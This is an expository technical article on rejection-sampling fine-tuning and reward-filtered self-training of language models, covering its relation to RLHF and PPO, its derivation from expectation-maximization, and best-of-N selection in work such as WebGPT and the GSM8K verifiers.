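# Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning and Reward-Filtered Self-Training of Language Models

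## What filtered self-training does

Filtered self-training is a method for improving a language model with its own output. Engineers sample several responses to each prompt, score them, discard the ones with low scores, and train the model further on the rest. Most papers call the method rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Filtered self-training is part of post-training, which turns a network trained to continue internet text into an assistant or a problem-solver. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can confirm the answer. Filtered self-training can follow any of them. In the chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference tuning, and notes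 that the literature has no standard implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of that response:

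$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the model is the policy, and an action is an entire response. Running the model ten times on the same prompt draws ten responses from a distribution, and some will be better than others. A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. Near zero, the sampler picks the most probable token almost every time, while at 1 it samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities.

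When each response is either right or wrong, the pass rate $p$ is the share of responses to a prompt that are correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, which for independent draws on one prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$. A pass rate of 0.2 gives a pass@10 of about 0.89, so a model that usually fails on a problem may still produce a correct solution among ten responses, and filtered self-training relies on such solutions for its training data.

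### Examples, reward models and checkers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to make a fixed set of example responses more probable. The loss is the negative log-probability of each example, $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, usually summed over only the response tokens so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

The SFT loss does not measure how good an example is, so quality has to be judged some other way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the loss treats an invented fact and a slightly odd choice of synonym as the same kind of mistake, and that it trains the model to imitate poor examples as faithfully as good ones.

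One candidate is a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and recorded which one they preferred. They then took a fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$, and trained it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

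where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to all of them changes no prediction. The target is also noisy. In that project the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model is therefore an estimate of human taste, and a response can score well by exploiting the estimate's errors.

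The alternative is a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns right or wrong. A checker is not fitted to anyone's preferences, so training cannot exploit errors in a learned estimate of those preferences. But it will accept a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. It also works only for tasks with checkable answers, which include much of mathematics and programming but very little ordinary conversation.

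### Classic RLHF and its four networks

The standard way to train against a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described its best-known form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then optimized the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

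The last step maximizes reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, measures in nats how far the new policy $P$ has moved from a reference $Q$, here the model before reinforcement learning. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $Q$, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of output, and to keep responses near those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

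Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of classic RLHF, needs four networks to do this.

| Network | What it does | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Reference | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |
| Critic (or value network) | Predicts the reward to expect | Yes |

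*OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up this pipeline, describes a single training step. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the penalty. The step then uses the critic's prediction to turn each score into an advantage, which is how much better or worse the response did than expected. PPO raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It clips the objective so that a single batch gives little incentive for a large change. A typical run repeats this step hundreds of times.

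The cost is considerable. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put PPO's memory use at more than three times that of SFT, and estimated that full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 220 gigabytes at a batch size of one. Their graphics processors held 80. They also found PPO erratic: on questions from StackExchange, models often learned to repeat their answers. Some of the expense comes from the plain set-up, however. By training small add-on matrices in place of the full weights, and by letting the four roles share one base network, the same team ran PPO in about 71 gigabytes at a batch size of four. But the four roles themselves remained, and *RPEG* (2026), a paper on cheaper training for reasoning models, still describes PPO with two trained networks and two frozen ones. (GRPO, a later algorithm, drops the critic.)

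### The loop

Filtered self-training keeps the sampling and the scoring, and replaces the rest with SFT:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a scorer, either a reward model or a checker.
2. Sample N candidates for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every candidate.
4. Apply an acceptance rule to decide which candidates to keep.
5. Fine-tune a model on the kept candidates with the ordinary SFT loss.
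6. Stop, or return to step 2 with the new model for another round.

Filtered self-training uses no critic, and sampling, scoring and training can run as separate jobs, so the networks don't have to be in memory together. In *Lecture 2* of his post-training course, Lambert describes the method as "just filtered supervised learning". If engineers show the user the highest-scoring response instead of training on it, they are doing best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and requires generating N responses for every query.

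The recipe leaves many choices open, including the number of candidates and the sampling temperature. Lambert's lecture suggests 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. With too few candidates, the selection is noisy. If the temperature is too low, the candidates are nearly identical and the scorer has little to choose between.

The acceptance rule changes which examples the model trains on. Lambert's chapter gives an example with five prompts and four scored candidates for each. Keeping the best candidate for each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five best candidates overall takes two from one prompt (scores of 0.9 and 0.7) and none from the prompt whose best candidate scored 0.6. Selecting across all prompts favours those on which the model already does well. Other systems keep every candidate that scores above a fixed threshold,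 or every candidate that a checker marks correct.

Filtered self-training also requires choosing which model to fine-tune (the one that produced the samples, an earlier checkpoint, or a different model) and how many rounds to run. The number of rounds determines how fresh the data are. Training data are on-policy if they come from the current model. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, separates a strict sense, in which exactly the current policy generated the data, from a looser one that also admits samples from the checkpoint at which a training stage began. PPO stays close to the strict sense because it draws new responses at every step. A round of filtered self-training satisfies the strict sense only until the first update, after which the model is learning from samples generated by a slightly older version of itself. More rounds narrow this gap but require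 more sampling.

Lambert's chapter also proposes a control model trained on candidates picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on filtered candidates does no better than the control, any gain came from the extra fine-tuning, not the scores.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, to which the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A checker accepts only the last two, so the pass rate is 0.2. Ten draws should yield two correct candidates on average.

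| Answer | Correct? | Probability before | Expected count in ten draws | Probability after an ideal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| B | No | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| D | Yes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In an ideal fit, with unlimited samples and a network that can match any distribution exactly, the new probabilities of C and D are their old ones divided by the pass rate, which gives 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. C remains three times as probable as D because the filter only checks correctness. A and B fall to zero, even though no training example penalizes them, because probabilities sum to one and any increase for C and D must come from A and B. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is $\log(1/0.2)\approx 1.61$ nats.

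Real batches vary by chance. About 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), ten draws contain no correct answer, and the prompt drops out of the training set. For a harder prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, this happens about 90% of the time, so the filter most often discards the prompts from which the model has the most to learn. It can also miss rare correct answers. D is absent from about 60% of batches of ten, and a model fitted closely to such a batch would learn to produce only C. In practice, fine-tuning moves the probabilities only part of the way, and since all prompts share the same weights, training on one changes the responses to others. Training is meant to have this wider effect, since a model that had only memorized the answers to its training prompts would be of little use.

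### A loose name

In statistics, rejection sampling uses an easy-to-sample distribution $q$ to draw from a target distribution $p$ that is hard to sample directly. One finds a constant $M$ such that $p(y) \le M q(y)$ for every $y$, draws $y$ from $q$, and accepts it with probability $p(y)/(M q(y))$. The accepted draws follow $p$ exactly, and each takes $M$ draws from $q$ on average.

Keeping every correct candidate fits this definition when the target is the policy restricted to correct answers. In the example, $M$ is 5, the acceptance probability is 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B, and one draw in five is kept on average.

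Most systems with a reward model keep the top scorer, which does not fit the statistical definition of rejection sampling. Suppose a reward model ranks D above C, C above B and B above A, and the engineers keep the best of ten candidates. They will keep D about 40% of the time, C 49%, B 11% and A almost never. With a hundred candidates, they would keep D more than 99% of the time. Extra draws therefore change the target distribution, whereas in the statistical method they yield more samples from the same one. Engineers who keep the top scorer also do not write down a target distribution of "good responses" or calculate acceptance probabilities from it. The name survives because both methods draw samples from an available distribution and discard the unwanted ones.

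### Substitute, weak form or separate tool

Filtered self-training and RLHF both start with a batch of scored responses from the model itself, but RLHF uses more of the batch. In the example, the loop trains on two candidates and deletes the other eight. PPO would train on all ten and directly lower the probability of the eight wrong ones. Lambert's textbook lists this negative feedback, which shows a model what responses to avoid, among the differences between RLHF and SFT.

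One could regard filtered self-training as a simpler substitute for PPO that gets most of the benefit without the critic or the instability. Santacroce and colleagues listed RAFT, an early version of the method, among the attempts to replace PPO's training process while keeping its advantages. One could also regard it as a weak form of reinforcement learning that doesn't use rejected samples as a negative signal and refreshes its data only once a round. A derivation from expectation-maximization, an older statistical technique, supports that reading. Lambert says in *Training Overview* that methods such as rejection sampling are far simpler than reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning still wins out.

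Yet the same chapter describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rejection sampling to train its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, even though it had a working reinforcement-learning system. DeepSeek used it between two stages of reinforcement learning, to turn the output of the first into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. Since DeepSeek didn't need a substitute for reinforcement learning, this suggests that the filter may be a different tool with its own purpose. People have disagreed, more or less openly, about which of the three it is for as long as they have trained language models this way.

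## Reward-weighted likelihood and expectation-maximization, 1997 to 2019

The argument that filtered self-training is a form of reinforcement learning is older than language models. It starts from a procedure that tries some actions, then refits the policy to them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a procedure of this kind that Hinton had proposed in 1989. Policy-gradient methods take small steps in the estimated direction of rising average reward. Hinton's procedure does not follow a gradient and can change the parameters by a large amount at once. Dayan and Hinton showed conditions under which average reward must still rise, by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting statistical models with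 unobserved variables.

Ten years later, Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robot arms. They considered gradient methods too slow for a robot that learns while it moves, and random search too likely to produce commands that a physical robot shouldn't execute. In reward-weighted regression, the robot acts with some random noise, each action receives a positive weight, and a regression fits the new policy to the weighted actions. Their policy was a normal distribution whose mean was linear in features of the robot's state, so the fit was ordinary weighted least squares:

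$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (\Phi^\top W \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top W Y$$

Here $\Phi$ holds the features, $Y$ the actions, and the diagonal matrix $W$ the weights. An action with weight 0 has no influence, so if every weight were 0 or 1, the method would reduce to plain regression on the good actions.

Peters and Schaal converted an action's cost $c$ into the weight $\tau e^{-\tau c}$, and after each pass reset $\tau$ to the inverse of the weighted average cost. As the robot finds lower-cost actions, $\tau$ rises and the weighting becomes more selective. In a one-dimensional test, learning was four times faster than with a fixed $\tau$. A simulated three-joint arm learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm needed about six hours and followed its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal.

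Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method in the late 1990s, first for simulating rare events and then for optimization. It is even closer to modern reward filtering. The method draws candidate solutions from a probability distribution, keeps the best few percent, refits the distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats. With a language model as the distribution, this is filtered self-training that keeps a top fraction of the samples.

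### Parsing, translation and speech

Researchers applied the idea to text through semantic parsing, the task of turning a question into a program such as a database query. The training data often pair questions with correct answers but omit the programs. Researchers can still sample programs from the model, run them, and train on the ones that return the right answer.

In *Beyond Human Data*, which introduced the filtered self-training method ReST-EM, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) call this older approach iterative maximum likelihood. They cite its earlier use in semantic parsing (Liang and colleagues, 2016; Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) and machine translation (Wu and colleagues, 2016). The method alternates between sampling and fitting on small batches of prompts. Singh and colleagues see two drawbacks for large models. Constantly switching between generation and training takes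 a lot of compute, and the policy can drift so far from the pretrained model that it does well on the target task but worse on others.

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, trained on altered versions of the reference answer $y^*$ instead of samples from the model. They sampled each version $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y,y^*)/\tau}$, where the reward $r$ was the negative edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. In speech recognition and translation, this worked better than training on the reference answers alone. The method requires sampling directly from the reward-weighted distribution, which is feasible for edit distance. With a reward model or a checker, one generally has to propose responses first and score them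 afterwards.

### The lower bound

The EM reading starts by treating reward as evidence about a yes-or-no event. Let $O=1$ mean that a response succeeds, and let

$$P(O=1 \mid x,y) = f(r(x,y))$$

where $f$ never decreases as reward rises and lies between 0 and 1. With a checker, $f$ is simply 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A policy with parameters $\theta$ then succeeds on prompt $x$ with probability

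$$S_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, f(r(x,y))$$

which for a checker is the pass rate. The aim is to increase $\log S_\theta(x)$. The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly.

Take any other distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that puts its probability on responses with $f>0$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average under $q$, and Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

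$$\log S_\theta(x) = \log \sum_y q(y \mid x)\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) f(r)}{q(y \mid x)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) f(r)}{q(y \mid x)} =: L(\theta,q)$$

EM raises this lower bound $L$ by changing $q$ and $\theta$ in turn.

**E-step.** Hold the current parameters $\theta_t$ fixed and choose $q$. Rearranging the definitions gives the gap between the two sides exactly:

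$$\log S_\theta(x) - L(\theta,q) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_\theta), \qquad q_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, f(r(x,y))}{S_\theta(x)}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore $q_{t+1}=q_{\theta_t}$, the current policy reweighted by success. Sampling from the policy and weighting each sample by $f$ approximates this distribution. The factor $\pi_\theta$ needs no separate calculation because likely responses already appear more often in the sample.

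**M-step.** Hold $q_{t+1}$ fixed and choose $\theta$. Only one part of $L$ depends on $\theta$, so

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_y q_{t+1}(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The M-step is SFT with a weight on each example. When a checker provides the reward, the weights are 0 or 1 before normalization, so the M-step is SFT on the correct responses.

Neither step can lower the bound, since each maximizes it over one argument:

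$$L(\theta_{t+1},q_{t+1}) \ge L(\theta_t,q_{t+1}) \ge L(\theta_t,q_t)$$

The success probability cannot fall either:

$$\log S_{\theta_{t+1}}(x) \;\ge\; L(\theta_{t+1},q_{t+1}) \;\ge\; L(\theta_t,q_{t+1}) \;=\; \log S_{\theta_t}(x)$$

The left inequality is Jensen's, the middle inequality holds because the M-step maximizes the bound, and the right equality holds because the E-step makes the bound tight.

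The proof assumes an exact E-step and an exact M-step, and language-model training has neither. Ten samples per prompt approximate the full distribution $q_{t+1}$ poorly. A model can fit the sampled correct responses better while assigning less probability to correct responses that the sample missed, and then its success probability may fall. The M-step assumption can be relaxed, since the argument only needs the new parameters to fit $q_{t+1}$ at least as well as the old ones, but training may not meet even this condition. Singh and colleagues restart every round from the original base model to limit overfitting, and a restarted model can end up with a worse fit than its predecessor. Because all prompts share one set of weights, the guarantee also applies only to the average of $\log S_\theta(x)$ over prompts, so the model may get worse on some of them.

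### What exact steps would do

If the network could represent any distribution, the M-step would make it match $q_{t+1}$ exactly. When the reward comes from a checker, this match is the ideal fit described in the earlier four-answer example, and a second step would change nothing.

The idealized theory therefore gives no reason to run more than one round with a checker. Real systems need more because samples are finite and fits are imperfect, and because training on one prompt can raise the pass rate on another. Sampling in the next round can then yield correct responses to prompts that had none in the last.

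With a positive real-valued reward $r$ as the weight, each exact step multiplies the policy by $r$ and renormalizes. After $t$ steps,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)^t\, \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Take two answers with rewards 1 and 2 and starting probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 2, 9 to 4, 9 to 8 and 9 to 16, so the better answer takes the lead in the fourth round. The average reward after one step is

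$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

with the expectations taken under the old policy. The gain comes entirely from the variance. If all of a model's responses to a prompt score the same, reward weighting has nothing to work with.

Now add 10 to both rewards. The better answer gains only a factor of 12/11 per round and needs 26 rounds to take the lead. This is awkward for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Weights of the form $e^{r/\beta}$ avoid the problem, since an added constant cancels on normalization. One exact step with these weights gives

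$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is also the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\pi_0$ as the reference, because that objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and is therefore largest at $\pi=\pi^*$. Taking $t$ steps is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $t$. With exact computation, then, reward-weighted SFT and KL-penalized reinforcement learning can reach the same policy. Any difference between them in practice must come from how they approximate it, or from an acceptance rule that uses different weights.

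### The first step is a policy gradient

The gradient of expected reward follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reward-weighted SFT on samples from an earlier policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

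Standard reinforcement learning and the EM version are identical before the first update, when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{old}}$. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between them to whether the samples come from the current policy or an older one.

The equality holds only when the model generated the responses itself. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the same two gradients for expert demonstrations. Reproducing the SFT gradient $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ with samples from the policy would require a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for the expert's answer and zero for everything else. That reward is very large when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Self-generated data don't have this distortion, because the model samples low-probability responses proportionally less often.

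Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta = 0$. Combined with the equality, this means the expected first step is the same whether correct responses get a reward of 1 and the rest are ignored, or all rewards are shifted down so that wrong responses get a negative reward. The negative rewards can make the gradient estimate less noisy, but they don't change its expected value.

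That holds only at the start. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from old samples, points out that without negative examples the objective has an upper bound and draws the policy toward the reward-weighted sampling distribution. Training stays stable, but the policy can move only so far before it needs fresh samples. With negative weights on old data, the objective has no maximum, because the log-probability of a wrong response can fall without limit. The paper describes the result as catastrophic failure of the model.

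### How much a hard prompt counts

Dividing by $S_\theta(x)$ in $q_{t+1}$ gives every prompt a total weight of one, however many correct responses it produced. Singh and colleagues derive their method from the success probability on a single prompt, but their training objective, $\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[r\log\pi_\theta]$, does not include this division. Under this objective, if a checker accepts eight of ten candidates for one prompt and one of ten for another, the first prompt contributes eight times as many examples.

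Leaving out the division changes the goal but doesn't break the proof. The pooled version is EM for the logarithm of the average success across prompts, with the sum running over prompts as well as responses. At the sampling policy, a prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $\nabla p$ to the pooled gradient. With per-prompt normalization it contributes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 counts ten times as much as it would in the gradient of expected reward.

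This full correction requires unlimited samples, because a prompt with no correct candidate receives no weight. With $N$ candidates per prompt and a total weight of one for each solved prompt, a prompt's expected contribution is $\nabla p$ times $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$.

| Pass rate | Multiplier, N = 1 | Multiplier, N = 10 | Multiplier, unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
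| 0.01 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 |

Normalization has no effect with a single candidate, and with ten candidates the multiplier can't exceed ten, however hard the prompt is. Capping the number of solutions kept per prompt also shifts weight toward hard prompts. But when correct reasoning is rare, lucky guesses may make up a larger share of the solutions the checker accepts, and normalization amplifies them too.

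### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Most collections of mathematics problems record the final answer but not the reasoning that a model should produce on the way to it. TRICE, a 2023 method by Phan and colleagues, treats that reasoning as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the model uses but the data do not contain. With $z$ for the reasoning and $y^*$ for the known answer, the success probability becomes

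$$S_\theta(x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)$$

The E-step then needs the distribution of reasoning given that it ended in $y^*$. Sampling whole solutions and keeping the correct ones draws from exactly this distribution, but takes very many samples when the pass rate is low. According to Singh and colleagues, TRICE instead uses Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods in which each sample depends on the previous one. It also adds a control variate, a correction term that reduces noise in the gradient.

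*BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the filter with reinforcement learning. The lower bound can be written as $\mathbb{E}_q[\log f] - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the form of the RLHF objective with reward $\log f$ and $\beta=1$. BRiTE therefore uses PPO to train a second model that approximates the E-step, then fine-tunes the original model on the reasoning that the second one generates. The paper reports a ten-point gain for Gemma-1.1-7B-it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and better results than with rejection sampling. However, the method requires a PPO run inside every E-step, and avoiding PPO was one of the filter's main attractions.

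### A bound that loosens

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, used a different inequality to ask what happens after the first step. Let $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the policy that produced the data. Since $u \ge 1+\log u$, for any non-negative reward

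$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\log\pi_\theta] + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side of the basic inequality is the reward-weighted SFT objective. At $u=1$ the two sides have the same value and the same slope, which matches the earlier gradient equality. For other values of $u$, each response adds $r(u-1-\log u)$ to the gap between them. A correct response ($r=1$) adds 0.31 if it is now twice as probable as when it was sampled ($u=2$), and 6.7 if it is ten times as probable ($u=10$). The SFT objective therefore becomes a less reliable guide to expected reward as training continues.

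Importance-weighted SFT weights each kept response by $q(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. The bound tightens as $q$ gets closer to the current policy.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the difference with a two-armed slot machine whose left arm pays out half the time and whose right arm always pays out. A policy that picks at random produces a filtered data set with twice as many right pulls as left. SFT on that data picks the right arm two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6, while importance weighting learns to pick it every time. Ordinary EM converges to the same policy if it draws new samples each round. Further exact rounds raise the share of right pulls to 4/5, then 8/9. If $q$ is the policy at the end of a round, the importance weights turn an average over the old samples into an estimate of the average over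 new samples from $q$, so importance weighting approximates the next round of EM without generating new samples.

Reweighting can't supply responses that the old sample missed, though, and the weights become erratic as the policy moves away from the one that generated the sample. For a long response, the weight is a product of thousands of token ratios. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and shrink the weights, warning that without limits the weights may grow out of bounds or effectively discard much of the filtered data.

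They tested the method on language models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. The resulting model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the MATH500 benchmark they were nearly equal. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is only three more problems solved. Most of the comparison figures came from earlier work rather than new runs. A different model had written the traces, and its probabilities were unavailable, so they used the starting Qwen model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the weights were not true importance weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a rival method, uses importance-weighted SFT as a baseline. It reports that the two methods behaved similarly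 during training but that importance-weighted SFT performed worse in the end. The mathematics of the loosening bound is sound, but these experiments don't establish how much a model trained on its own samples gains from a tighter bound.

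## Best-of-N selection and training a model to match it, 2020 to 2024

Selecting good responses is useful even without training on them. Researchers at OpenAI first used best-of-N sampling to test reward models, and soon found that it could outperform reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model on the selected responses avoids the need to generate N responses for every query, but the resulting model tends to perform worse than best-of-N itself.

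### An optimizer that needs no training

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far one can optimize against a scoring rule before higher scores stop meaning better summaries. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and asked people to judge the ones each rule ranked first. Summaries chosen by ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference. Best-of-N suits this kind of test because it depends only on how a rule orders the candidates, not on the scale of the scores.

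They also compared best-of-N with PPO. At the same average reward, labelers found the two about equally good, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Their best-of-512 policy had a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from that model, and their two final PPO policies had 14 and 18. Training the larger PPO policy took about 320 GPU-days.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used best-of-N on grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a dataset they built, and sampled 100 solutions to each problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. Because the correct answer is unknown at test time, they trained a second network, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one became the model's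 answer. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger, although the verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They also found that fine-tuning the generator for more epochs kept improving its accuracy on a single guess but sharply reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses. They stopped fine-tuning after two epochs to keep the candidates diverse.

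### WebGPT and the comparison with PPO

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) published the first prominent comparison of selection and reinforcement learning in *WebGPT*. They taught GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum using a text-based web browser. They first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They optimized against the reward model in two ways, by PPO with a KL penalty and by best-of-N with 4, 16 or 64 answers.

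With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to the supervised model's answer 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answer to the supervised model's 58% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Applying best-of-N to the PPO model was little better than best-of-N alone.

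Best-of-64 used more compute to answer each question than PPO, since it generates 64 answers and PPO generates one. Nakano and colleagues offered several other explanations for the result. With many attempts, a model can visit more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful, and PPO needs careful tuning. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by supervised and best-of-N policies, so its scores may have been more reliable for best-of-N than for PPO. PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which gives best-of-N less to choose between and may explain why combining the two added so little.

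Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of inference compute, sampling several answers and selecting the best was worthwhile at every model size they tried. Efficient combinations included 4 answers from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the 175-billion-parameter model. Lambert lists WebGPT among the early papers that used rejection sampling. Nakano and colleagues also used that term, but they did not fine-tune a model on the selected answers.

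### FeedME

OpenAI trained some of its commercial models on selected samples. Its model index for researchers described a method called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used FeedME for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which it offered to customers in 2022, then switched to PPO for text-davinci-003.

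FeedME is an early deployed case of filtered self-training in which people scored the samples and a fixed threshold determined which were kept. It had no reward model whose errors training could exploit, but people had to rate every candidate. The share of samples that pass such a threshold depends heavily on the model. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labelers gave the top rating to 20% of summaries from the larger supervised model and 45% of those from the PPO model. The index listed methods but reported no experiments, so one can't tell how much the filtered samples helped beyond the demonstrations.

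### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-N has a simple enough structure that one can write down its output distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume that different responses never tie. All N candidates score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all score lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$. The winner is $y$ when the first event happens without the second, so

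$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

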